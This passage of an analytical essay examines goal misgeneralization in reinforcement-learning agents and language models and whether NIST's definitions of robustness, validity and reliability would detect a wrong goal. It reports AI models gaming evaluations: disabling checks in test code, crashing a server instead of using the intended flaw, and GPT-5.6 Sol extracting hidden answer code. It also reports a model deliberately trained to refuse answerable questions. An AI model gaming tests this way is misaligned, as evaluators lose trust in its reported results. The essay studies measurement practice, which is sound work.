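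Shape influenced these choices more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. Both teams trained the same general type of image-processing network with the same family of algorithm, but used different objects and mazes. It would be rash to use a general rule about shape and colour to predict an agent's proxy.

The order of training also mattered. After training on the second object, the agent kept some of its preference for features of the first, even when the second object didn't share them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features. Developers who test only for the most recent training goal could miss a preference left over from an earlier stage.

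Brown and Young studied how goals generalize, and most of their test choices have no wrong answer. For example, developers who train an agent to seek red crosses haven't specified whether it should prefer a black cross to a red ring. The mazes are also only eight squares by eight. Still, the study makes it less likely that purposeful behaviour in new situations is peculiar to a few well-chosen games.

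### How many separating levels are enough?

The 2% result in CoinRun might suggest that a small proportion of unusual levels will fix the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) investigated how far that holds in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can do badly there on the intended goal, so these levels are separating conditions.

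They argue that ordinary training can stop at an agent with the wrong goal when separating levels are rare. Let α be the share of separating levels in training, with rewards scaled so that the total for each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible on all the other levels and loses at most 1 on each separating level, so on average it falls short of the best possible agent by no more than α. Real training never finds the exact best agent, but stops within a small margin, ε, of the best. If α is no greater than ε, training can stop at the agent that pursues the proxy. For example, with 1% separating levels and a margin of 2%, the loss is too small to rule that agent out.

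This proves only that the failure is possible, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents in three kinds of grid maze. A mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner, cheese that was usually on a dish, or keys for chests. They varied the share of levels that separated the intended goal from the wrong one, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training, agents in the corner and key mazes misgeneralized until that share reached about 10%, while 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization in the dish maze. The 2% that worked for CoinRun therefore does not apply generally, and Langosco and colleagues had not tried smaller nonzero shares.

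The reward was correct by design. To show that the agents were still skilled, the researchers scored them on the proxy goal as well as the intended one. The misgeneralizing agents did well on ordinary levels, and they also scored well on the proxy goal in levels where the two goals required different behavior.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy based on regret, the gap between an agent's result on a level and the best possible result. An automatic adversary looks for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary supplies more of those levels. The researchers prove that if this process works perfectly, it rules out goal misgeneralization on any mixture of the available levels.

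In practice, when 1% of the corner maze levels were separating levels, every version of the method avoided a failure that ordinary training produced. The best version succeeded in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was a separating level, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible result for each level. When it had to estimate that result from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests environment. The method also needs someone or something to generate separating levels and score them correctly, which is simple for a maze but much harder for a hospital.

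Nait El Barj and Sautory tried to solve the problem without changing the training levels. They repeated the experiment in which cheese always lies near the top right corner, and gave records of the agent's runs to GPT-4, a language model. 80% of its responses stated that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in training. GPT-4 then compared pairs of runs from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the researchers used its preferences to train a new reward model for the agent. They tested ten sizes for the area where the cheese could lie in training. For seven of them, the agents with the new reward model earned more reward in the test mazes than agents with the original reward. There was no gain when the cheese always lay in a single spot, which was the case that most needed improvement.

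They also usefully separate capability, measured by reward in training, from generalization, measured by reward in unfamiliar mazes. Their own agents earned the maximum training reward of 10 in every condition, so nobody could have predicted from that reward how the agents would do when the cheese moved.

### Evidence from language models

The evidence for language models is thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to explain goal misgeneralization. One difficulty is that faulty feedback is hard to rule out as the cause of an unwanted habit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that faulty feedback and goal misgeneralization can also occur together.

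Shah and colleagues provided an early example with Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their prompt contained ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the value of each unknown in a sum such as "x + y − 3" and then evaluates it. Every sum in the prompt had exactly two unknowns. The researchers then tested Gopher on sums with zero to three unknowns, using 100 different prompts for each case. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, as in "6 + 2", it tended to output a needless question such as "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

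The examples were all correct, and the prompt told the computer to give the value once it knew all the variables. The ten dialogues fit "ask for the unknowns" and "ask at least one question" equally well. The habit of asking at least one question is harmless, and it came from a prompt rather than from training, so it is weak evidence about the goals a model acquires in training.

InstructGPT is a more worrying candidate, but an ambiguous one. OpenAI trained it on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions, where informative answers were right. But the people who rated its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, and some of them may have preferred the harmful answers. In that case the feedback would have been faulty. Shah and colleagues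 list InstructGPT only as a possible example.

The same doubt applies to emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow topic makes a language model behave badly across many others. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses it alongside goal misgeneralization as another form of unintended generalization. But the training data in such studies include harmful advice and examples of reward hacking, a form of specification gaming. No developer who wanted a well-behaved model would endorse those examples, so the feedback wasn't correct, even though the spread of the behaviour is surprising.

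*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a causal explanation that would apply to good data as well. Whoever compiles a set of training examples has a purpose, which determines both the task in the examples and the persona, or character, that appears to be performing it. Task and persona therefore occur together in every example, so the model cannot learn one without the other, just as the coin agent could not separate the coin from the right-hand end. The model can then show the persona in response to prompts unrelated to the task.

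In the clearest recent experiment with a language model, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a fault into a small model, Gemma 3 1B. They labelled each of a set of multiple-choice science questions "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", then trained the model on 1,500 transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model responded as each character about half the time.

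Next, the researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding each correct answer. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. On identical questions labelled B, its accuracy fell from 0.40 to zero, and it now responded as Alice almost every time. It could still answer such questions correctly, because only the label differed. Training on B instead had the opposite effect, and the pattern also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

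The reward in the second stage was correct, but in the first stage the researchers had deliberately trained the model to refuse questions it could answer. The experiment therefore shows that correct feedback can strengthen a bad pattern already in a model, but not how often such patterns arise on their own. Barzdukas and colleagues themselves call the construction artificial and present it as an existence proof.

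Refusing a question is also arguably not skilful pursuit of another goal, and a variant of the experiment partly addresses this. Instead of refusing, the characters gave the letter after the correct one, so they answered C when the solution was B. A model has to work out the right answer to do this consistently. The small model couldn't solve every question, so it couldn't do this perfectly, but as before, training on one label lowered its accuracy on the other.

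In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues replaced the labels with years to imitate a developer who keeps retraining a model on recent work. They planted characters that each answered questions up to a cutoff year of 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on questions marked 2025 improved the model's accuracy for 2025, and training on questions marked 2026 then improved it for 2026. After both rounds, its accuracy on questions marked 2027 was still zero.

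## Can "maintain its level of performance" register a wrong goal?

NIST's definition of robustness can register a wrong goal, but only if the evaluator measures success at the intended goal, tests the system in a separating condition, and looks at the results from that condition on their own. The definition doesn't require any of these steps. An evaluator who skips one could test the coin agent, which runs to the right-hand end of the level wherever the coin is, and honestly report that it maintained its level of performance.

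### What the evaluator has to fill in

Nobody can test whether a system maintains "its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" without first making four decisions. Written as an inequality, the definition would be that a system is robust if

m(c) ≥ m(c₀) − e for every c in C

Here m is the measure of "performance", such as the percentage of levels in which the agent gets the coin. C is the set of conditions that make up the "variety of circumstances", and c is any one of them. The score in the baseline condition, c₀, is "its level". The tolerance, e, is how far the score can fall before the evaluator concludes that the system hasn't maintained that level.

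NIST uses no symbols, so this is an interpretation, but philosophers have analysed robustness in a similar way. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue in *Beyond generalization* that robustness in machine learning always involves one thing (the "target") staying stable while another (the "modifier") changes. The modifier changes within a limited range, and the target can vary within some tolerance. In the coin game, the target would be the agent's score and the modifier would be the coin's position. They observe that leaving the range of situations unspecified "makes it hard to operationalize the concept". They also think the right tolerance depends on the use, and would allow less variation in software that supports clinical decisions than in a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

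Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, discusses the same definition and gives a model's performance in deployment as an example of a target. Naming performance as the target isn't enough, because an evaluator would still have to decide what the model must do to perform well.

The baseline or the tolerance alone can determine whether a system counts as robust. A poor system can pass if the baseline is poor, as with the X-ray sorter that misses 45 of every 100 urgent scans from either scanner, and almost any system passes with a tolerance of 70 points. A careful evaluator will avoid both mistakes. The measure and the conditions are harder to choose, because a system with a wrong goal can pass even when the choice is reasonable.

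### One agent, three verdicts

The following example uses invented figures. An evaluator runs the coin agent on 1,000 levels with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end and on another 1,000 with the coin elsewhere. The agent "finishes" a level if it gets the coin or reaches the right-hand end without dying or getting stuck. The evaluator allows performance to fall by up to 2 percentage points.

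With the coin in its usual place, the agent finishes 95% of levels and gets the coin in 95%. With the coin moved, it finishes 94% and gets the coin in 30%, mostly because the coin happens to lie in its path. The evaluator also tests the agent on a set of 1,000 levels, 2% of which have a moved coin.

| Measure | Test levels | Baseline score | Test score | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
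| Levels finished | Coin moved in all of them | 95% | 94% | −1 point | Passes |
| Coins collected | Coin moved in all of them | 95% | 30% | −65 points | Fails |
| Coins collected | Coin moved in 2% of them | 95% | 93.7% | −1.3 points | Passes |

The same agent follows the same strategy in every row. A tolerance of 2 points is reasonable, because two samples of 1,000 levels will often differ by a point through luck alone, and an evaluator with no tolerance would fail many systems that hadn't changed.

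### Three ways to pass with a wrong goal

An evaluator may choose a measure that tracks the agent's competence or its proxy goal. "Levels finished" tracks both, because the agent needs skill to get past the pits and monsters, and its proxy goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level. An evaluator has good reasons to pick this measure, since a program can compute it automatically, it applies to other games of the same type, and it doesn't depend on where the level's designer put the coin.

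Freiesleben and Grote point out that robustness is trivial when changing the modifier has no effect on the target. An agent that ignores coins will finish about as many levels wherever the coins are, so its steady completion rate in the moved-coin levels is little evidence in its favour.

Any system that meets Shah and colleagues' criteria for goal misgeneralization maintains its level of performance on some task. They required each of their examples to include "some non-trivial task" on which the system achieves a near-optimal score in the new situation. For the coin agent, the task is reaching the end of the level. The system also does well at this task in training, because otherwise it would not have fitted the feedback. The wording of NIST's definition allows an evaluator to measure performance on this task, in which case the system would pass.

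Even an evaluator who counts coins will miss the wrong goal if it leads to the same behavior as the intended goal in every test condition. Suppose the evaluator tries new backgrounds, faster monsters, wider pits and longer levels, 50 conditions in all, but leaves the coin at the right-hand end. The agent might get about 95% of the coins in every condition. This would show that the agent's skills are robust, but the 50 conditions would provide no more evidence about its goal than one would.

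Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such uninformative levels "non-distinguishing", meaning that every strategy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. They are concerned with training, but the definition applies equally to tests. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also performs optimally on the intended goal in a non-distinguishing level, so its score there cannot show that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

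An agent that pursues the proxy won't always do badly at the intended goal in a distinguishing level. For example, if the coin lies on one of two equally fast paths to the right-hand end, an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes get it. An evaluator who moved the coin in only one level could easily see the agent pick it up by chance, so one distinguishing level may not be enough.

In the third row of the table, the evaluator uses the right measure and includes moved coins, but the agent still passes because the evaluator averages the results across all levels. The agent gets the coin in 931 of the 980 levels where it is in its usual place and in about 6 of the 20 where it has moved, for a pooled score of about 93.7%. Each additional percentage point of moved-coin levels lowers that score by 0.65 points, so the agent passes if they make up 3% of the test set and fails at 4%. At 2%, an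 agent that did this well on the ordinary levels would pass even if it missed every moved coin, because its score would be 93.1%, which is within the tolerance.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a similar result about training, where rare separating levels may not be enough to rule out an agent with the wrong goal. If developers draw test levels from the same mix as training levels, separating levels that were too rare to correct the agent's goal may also be too rare to lower its test score noticeably.

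The evaluator in the example already has enough data to find the fault. An agent that was as good at getting moved coins as it was at getting unmoved ones would get about 19 in those 20 levels. This agent got 6, and the difference is far too large to be luck. The evaluator only needs to report the results for those levels separately.

The inequality above rules out this kind of averaging because it requires the system to pass in every condition. NIST's phrase "under a variety of circumstances" could mean in each circumstance or across all of them together. NIST comes closest to addressing this in its paragraph on accuracy, where it notes that measurements "may include disaggregation of results for different data segments", but the word "may" makes this optional. An evaluator who did break down the results would also have to think to break them down by the coin's position, which is unlikely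 unless someone already suspects that the position matters.

### Does "performance" already mean the intended task?

One could object that this interpretation is too literal. When people talk about an employee's performance, they mean how well the employee does the job, and "performance" in a definition of robustness likewise means how well the system does its intended task. On that reading, the coin agent's performance fell from 95% to 30%, so the agent isn't robust, and the definition registers the wrong goal.

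Researchers who study goal misgeneralization use "robustness" in this way. Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization "a specific form of robustness failure", part of a broader set of problems that includes every case in which a model behaves poorly in new conditions. Langosco and colleagues originally called it "objective robustness failure". They changed the name to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards and to avoid having two terms for one thing, but they still classify it as a failure to generalize.

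NIST's text also supports this. Directly after the definition, NIST describes robustness as a goal for "appropriate system functionality" in a broad set of conditions. If an agent built to collect coins runs past them, it would be odd to call its behavior appropriate.

The objection is probably right about what NIST meant, since it is hard to imagine anyone there looking at the second row of the table and calling the agent robust. But evaluators have to use the definition before they know that anything is wrong, and it helps them less than the objection suggests.

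Shah and colleagues can call this a robustness failure because they judge behaviour by the developers' scoring rule, which rewards the coin agent for getting the coin. NIST's definition includes no such rule, so an evaluator has to supply one.

Shah and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of objective, following earlier work, and an evaluator could measure performance against any of them:

- The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind. Measured against it, both the coin agent and a system that games its scoring rule do badly. But it exists only in people's heads until someone turns it into a test.
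- The design objective is what the designers actually use to build the system, such as a reward. The coin agent does badly by this standard when the coin moves, because its reward was correct. A system that games a flawed scoring rule does well.
- The revealed objective is whatever best describes the system's behaviour. The coin agent does very well at moving right.

An evaluator could grade a system against its revealed objective by accident. Before anyone moved a coin, "complete the level" would have been a fair description of the agent's task, because completing a level and getting the coin always went together. If the developers had written that in the documentation, an evaluator who followed it would have measured performance at the proxy.

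NIST also says that robustness requires a system to "perform exactly as it does under expected uses", which could mislead an evaluator in the same way. Taken literally, this favours the coin agent over an agent with the intended goal. The coin agent runs right and jumps over things, as it did in training. An agent with the intended goal might have to stop halfway or turn back, which it never had to do before. NIST presumably means that the results should be as good as before, but an evaluator needs to know which results matter to read the sentence that way.

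Common practice gives the objection some further support. Current methods mostly measure robustness with task metrics such as accuracy, according to *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*. For a classifier with correct labels, accuracy reflects the intended task, so an evaluator can get the right measure by following convention. For example, if an X-ray sorter relies on marks that one scanner leaves on urgent scans, its accuracy will fall on scans from a machine that leaves no marks.

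With agents, convention is less helpful, because success is often scored by an automatic program. NIST's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, has found that such programs can be wrong. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how CAISI searched its past test records for cases where a model exploited a gap between what a task was "intended to measure and its implementation". In one internal test, models were supposed to attack a server through a particular security flaw. In at least 4.8% of the records, the model instead succeeded by crashing the server with a flood of requests or a similar generic attack. On a set of programming problems, some models passed by disabling the checks in the test code, in about 0.2% of the records.

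In a related text on these evaluations, NIST writes that scoring functions "must capture the evaluator's intent". This warning would be unnecessary if "performance" automatically meant performance at the intended task.

The objection also addresses only one of the three ways to pass. Even if everyone agrees that performance means getting the coin, the agent still passes if the coin is at the right-hand end of every test level, or if levels with moved coins make up 2% of a pooled score.

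### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

A case from June 2026 shows how much a "level of performance" can depend on what counts as success. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model on a set of software tasks. METR reports such results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

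GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in a larger share of its attempts than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass.

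METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. There are too few long tasks to support the higher ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Discarding attempts makes this worse because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. In terms of the inequality, counting the attempts as successes changes the measure, while discarding them also changes the set of conditions.

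This is specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization, and it shows only that the choice of measure matters. METR wasn't comparing the model's performance in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and its results don't suggest that the model had learned a proxy goal from correct feedback. Lenient scoring gives a cheating model too much credit, whereas the coin agent gets the low score it deserves once someone moves the coin and counts the coins it collects.

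METR's standard method is a sensible way to avoid giving credit for cheating. But the resulting figure of 11.3 hours doesn't show how many of the failures were on tasks the model couldn't do and how many were on tasks it could have done honestly.

### One low score, two possible faults

The same thing happens when an evaluator tests the coin agent correctly and its score falls. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a second agent seeks the coin wherever it is. It does as well as the first agent when the coin is in its usual place, but the rearranged levels confuse it. With the coin moved, it dies or gets stuck in 700 of 1,000 levels and gets the coin in the other 300.

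| Agent | Coins collected, usual place | Coins collected, coin moved | Levels finished, coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, runs right | 95% | 30% | 94% |
| Clumsy, seeks the coin | 95% | 30% | 30% |

Both agents' coin scores fall by 65 points. If performance means collecting coins, an evaluator using NIST's definition would correctly judge that neither agent is robust. But one agent has the wrong goal and the other has lost its skill, and an evaluator who records only coins cannot tell which is which.

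Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, made this point before anyone had published experiments on goal misgeneralization. Mikulik proposed splitting robustness into two quantities, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", for systems that learn to search for ways to achieve an objective of their own. The competent agent would be high on capabilities and low on alignment, and the clumsy one would be the reverse.

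Mikulik also explained why people usually settle for a single number, the difference between a system's performance on the intended objective in familiar conditions and in new ones, or m(c₀) − m(c) in the notation above. This number is easy to define, while there was no obvious way to measure the other two quantities. Mikulik offered the idea only as an intuitive picture.

For the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found a practical substitute. They counted how often an agent died or got stuck, as a sign of lost capability, and how often it reached the end of the level without the coin, as a sign of a wrong goal. They took the first count from levels like those in training and the second from levels with randomly placed coins, so the counts describe different games. An evaluator who recorded both outcomes in the levels with randomly placed coins would get something like the last two columns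 of the table.

Making the coins invisible, as both research groups did, would add evidence. The competent agent should still bump into about 30% of them, because it wasn't steering towards them. The clumsy agent was steering towards them, so it should get fewer.

Finding a second outcome to count is harder when a system doesn't play a game with pits and a finish line. Readers of *2-D Robustness* debated whether one can separate competence from goals at all. One suggested using an algorithm to infer which reward would best explain a system's behaviour in new conditions. The evaluator would then train a new system on that reward and count the steps it needed to do equally well. A high count would suggest that the original system had kept a lot of skill, whatever its goal was.

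Another participant pointed out that inferring a system's goal in this way will give the wrong answer if the system plans badly but the observer assumes it plans perfectly. For example, a robot that can't find its way to a charging station might seem to have the goal of standing in a corner. There is no general method for inferring a system's skill and goal separately from its behaviour without further assumptions.

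The same participant thought this was less of an obstacle in practice, because evaluators usually have more evidence than the behaviour itself. They can train a system a little further, or change its instructions, and see what happens. In the coin example, they could briefly train each agent with moved coins. The competent agent can already cross a level, so it only has to learn where to go and should improve quickly. The clumsy agent already heads for the coin, but would have to relearn how to stay alive on the way.

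## Do validation, reliability and accuracy catch what robustness misses?

Validation comes closest, because it checks a system against the requirements of its intended use, and those requirements can include the intended goal. But it can catch a wrong goal only as far as someone has spelled out the requirements, and many natural descriptions of a task fit a proxy goal just as well.

### Writing the goal into the requirements

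If the documentation requires the agent only to complete levels, an evaluator who follows it will validate the agent without making a mistake. A requirement to get the coin is better, but the evaluator could still test the agent only on ordinary levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end. A requirement to get the coin wherever it is makes clear that the evaluator must test more than one coin position.

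| Written requirement | Ordinary levels | Levels with the coin moved | Does the wording call for moved coins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes levels | Met | Met | No |
| Gets the coin | Met | Not met | No |
| Gets the coin wherever it lies | Met | Not met | Yes |

The last wording looks obvious to anyone who knows how the experiment turned out, but to write it beforehand, the developers would have had to notice that the coin never moved in training. A hospital with an X-ray sorter would find such gaps in training harder to notice. The requirement "flags urgent scans whichever scanner produced them" covers a new scanner, but not children's scans or marks that staff leave on urgent cases. The hospital could require the sorter to flag urgent scans in all circumstances. That would cover everything, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a test.

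The intended use can also be so narrow that the wrong goal makes no difference. A games studio that will always put the coin at the right-hand end could correctly validate the agent for that use, though not for any other.

### Why a correct reward doesn't settle validation

ISO/IEC (2025), in a draft guide to verifying and validating AI systems, write that people can verify some AI systems against their specifications. They can validate some against "the implied and explicit needs of end-users and organizations". The word "implied" is useful here. Nobody may have written that the agent should get the coin wherever it lies, but the developers would certainly say so if asked. The definition that NIST quotes mentions only "requirements", and a reader of the AI RMF might look no further than what the developers wrote down. (The ISO/IEC text isn't final, as it went back to committee in October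 2025.)

A reward works much like a specification. Developers can verify the coin game's reward program by checking that it awards points only when the agent touches a coin, and they can check that the agent earned high rewards in training. Both checks would correctly pass. But neither is evidence of how the agent behaves in levels where the coin is elsewhere, because the reward program never scored the agent on such levels during training.

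Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) also note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that goal misgeneralization can occur even if the specification is correct. They add that the specification "changes at deployment", but in the coin game the scoring rule stayed the same.

### Reliable with the wrong goal

Reliability depends on "given conditions". Suppose the requirement is to get the coin and the given conditions are ordinary levels. In the invented figures used earlier, the agent gets the coin in 95% of those levels. In the other 5% it dies or gets stuck, as an equally skilled agent with the intended goal would. The wrong goal causes none of these failures, so it has no effect on reliability under those conditions.

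The result would change completely if the given conditions included moved coins. But the definition lets the evaluator choose those conditions, and NIST describes reliability as a matter of "overall correctness" under the conditions of expected use. Those conditions won't include moved coins if the developers never thought of moving them.

The time interval can also matter. The agents that collected too many shields had trained on 25-step games, where shields were worth having, and their fault became clear only in 200-step games. An evaluator who tested over 200 steps and counted apples could have found the fault without suspecting anything about shields.

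Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to a NIST draft on benchmark tests for language models, divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. In what they call preliminary findings, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

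The coin agent would score high on consistency because it runs to the right every time. It illustrates ISO/IEC's observation that consistent behaviour isn't always desirable when the environment changes. But the Princeton researchers also recommend running each task several times to see whether a system fails on the same tasks or different ones. If the coin has been moved in some test levels, an agent with the wrong goal should keep failing on the levels where the coin is out of its way. A clumsy agent might also keep failing at the same difficult jump, so the pattern wouldn't prove anything about goals, but it would give the evaluator a short list of levels to examine.

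### What is the true value of a run to the right?

To measure the coin agent's accuracy, an evaluator has to choose a true value to compare its actions with.

The simplest option is to compare the result of each level with a true value of "coin collected". Accuracy is then the share of levels in which the agent gets the coin, and it has all the weaknesses of that measure.

The evaluator could instead compare the agent's moves with those of an expert player. An expert also runs right in ordinary levels, so the agent's moves would match closely. When the coin is elsewhere, their moves would differ, and the evaluator could see exactly where. But many different sequences of jumps lead to the same coin, and this method would give a good agent a lower score for taking another route.

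One part of the coin agent, the critic, does produce estimates, and the reward that follows is a true value in the ordinary sense. The critic rated the end wall highest with or without a coin, so its estimates should be far too high when the agent reaches a wall without one. An evaluator who compared the estimates with the rewards would learn that the critic associates reward with the wall, but this too would show up only in levels where the coin had been moved.

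Most tests of agents compare only results. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should study the full record of what an agent did, because a pass or fail doesn't show how the agent got there. For example, an agent that fixes a software bug may have understood the bug or copied the fix from the project's history.

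Such a record wouldn't help in ordinary coin levels, because an agent that seeks the coin takes the same path as one that runs to the right. It is more promising for language models that write out their reasoning, because Kirgis and colleagues say that intent often appears there before any action reflects it.

### What Measure 2.5 asks of a test

Under Measure 2.5, an organisation demonstrates that its system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the system generalizes beyond the conditions of its development. NIST's *Measure*, the part of the Playbook with suggested actions for testing, tells organisations to establish ways of measuring construct, internal and external validity. All of these are properties of a test and its results. (NIST isn't entirely consistent. Under Measure 2.3, it gives false positive and false negative rates as examples of "validity", whereas in the framework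 itself they are measures of accuracy.)

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. An evaluator would have trouble defending "levels finished" as evidence that the agent seeks coins. Counting coins in ordinary levels correctly measures how many the agent gets there. The count lacks construct validity only if the evaluator uses it to judge whether the agent seeks coins, since an agent that ignores them can score just as well.

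Internal validity, in NIST's words, means that the "relationship being tested is not influenced by other factors or variables". In ordinary levels the coin is at the right-hand end, so an agent that runs right could be heading for either, though the evaluator presumably believes it is heading for the coin. To tell which, the evaluator has to change the coin without changing the right-hand end, by moving the coin or making it invisible.

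NIST recommends "experimental design principles" in the same list, and this is the most useful advice in Measure 2.5 for finding a wrong goal. The evaluator can test whether the coin affects the agent's behavior without having to guess what the agent is pursuing instead.

Kirgis and colleagues use "internal validity" differently, to mean whether a score reflects the capability the test is meant to measure, which is closer to NIST's construct validity. In their case study of a benchmark based on airline customer service, errors and ambiguities in the tasks made one measure understate agents' capability by nearly 50%. A low score can therefore result from flaws in the test, and an evaluator should rule these out before attributing the score to the agent's skill or goal.

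NIST also asks for external validity when organisations measure accuracy, but this can fail to reveal a wrong goal. "Levels finished" has excellent external validity, because the agent finishes nearly as many levels with the coin moved as without. The coin count lacks external validity, but an evaluator can see this only when the coin is moved. An evaluator who finds that a poor measure has good external validity may trust that measure more.

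The instruction to document limits could help even if nobody suspects a wrong goal. Developers could usefully record "Tested only with the coin at the right-hand end" without knowing what the agent had learned. They would first have to notice that the coin's position never changed, and people tend to record what they varied in a test more readily than what they left unchanged. Searching the training levels for features that stay constant would make them more likely to notice.

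NIST also suggests logging the input whenever someone tries to use a system outside its range of validity. A moved coin will trigger the log if the documented range is "coin at the right-hand end", but not if it is "any level of the game".

### The evaluator's proxy and the agent's proxy

In Measure 2.5, NIST warns about "proxies", by which it means the indicators a development team chooses to measure concepts that nobody can observe directly, such as honesty or a person's suitability for a job. The word has a different meaning in the coin agent's "proxy goal", which the agent acquired in training without anyone choosing it.

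NIST cites a paper on this problem, *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which discusses software that selects US patients for extra care. Developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the cost of each patient's care as an indicator of need. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

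The developers designed the software to predict costs, and it did. The fault was in the target they gave it, so this isn't goal misgeneralization. It is more like specification gaming, except that the software didn't have to exploit anything.

The evaluator's proxy and the agent's proxy can coincide, and then the flaw in the evaluator's indicator hides the agent's wrong goal. For example, if the evaluator uses "levels finished" as an indicator of coin-seeking, the score rises as the agent gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. Such a match is more likely because both proxies come from the same training levels, where the evaluator chose something that correlated with coins and the agent learned something that correlated with reward.

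NIST says that without construct validity and other kinds of validation, confounding variables and "potential spurious correlations" may go undetected. It advises demonstrating that the indicator measures the right concept. One common way to do this is to check for convergent validity, meaning that the indicator agrees with other measures of the same concept. In ordinary levels, "levels finished" and "coins collected" agree almost perfectly, so the faulty indicator would pass this check.

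Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between poorly validated measures can produce "a false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending and treats arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that make the same assumption.

Discriminant validity is more useful here. It concerns whether a measure also picks up some other concept. To check it, researchers could write a simple program that is good at running right and jumping over things but can't detect coins. If the program scores as well as the agent on the same test, the test can't show that the agent seeks coins. NIST doesn't name discriminant validity in Measure 2.5, but Jacobs and Wallach describe it as one of seven aspects of construct validity.

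Another of the seven is predictive validity, whether a measure predicts other things that should be related to the concept. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from predicting well on fresh data, which computer scientists routinely check. A good score on fresh levels with the coin in its usual place would pass that routine check. To test predictive validity, an evaluator might check whether the agent turns back for a coin it has passed, as an agent that seeks coins should.

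### How often do evaluators check?

Many language-model benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, reports a review of 445 benchmarks by 29 experts. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions lacked general agreement. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

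Bean and colleagues recommend that evaluators check whether a system's failures correlate with something other than the concept under test. This check would catch the coin agent if the test included some moved coins, because the agent's failures would correlate strongly with the coin's position and hardly at all with the number of pits and monsters.

Tests also tend to cover whatever is easy to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% of the evaluations included technical performance, 30% included assessments centred on people, and 15% included both. This is a problem of content validity, the degree to which a test covers a whole concept. A test that uses only ordinary levels has the same weakness if it is meant to measure whether a system gets the coin wherever it lies.

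More benchmarks won't necessarily help. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied statistical methods that combine many benchmark scores into estimates of a few underlying capabilities. With existing methods, the estimated capabilities often tracked model size. Similarly, coins collected and levels finished could rise together across coin agents at different stages of training because both depend on skill, so their agreement wouldn't show which goal the agents were pursuing. Kearns addresses the problem by including model size explicitly in the statistics, and an evaluator could likewise compare agents of equal skill.

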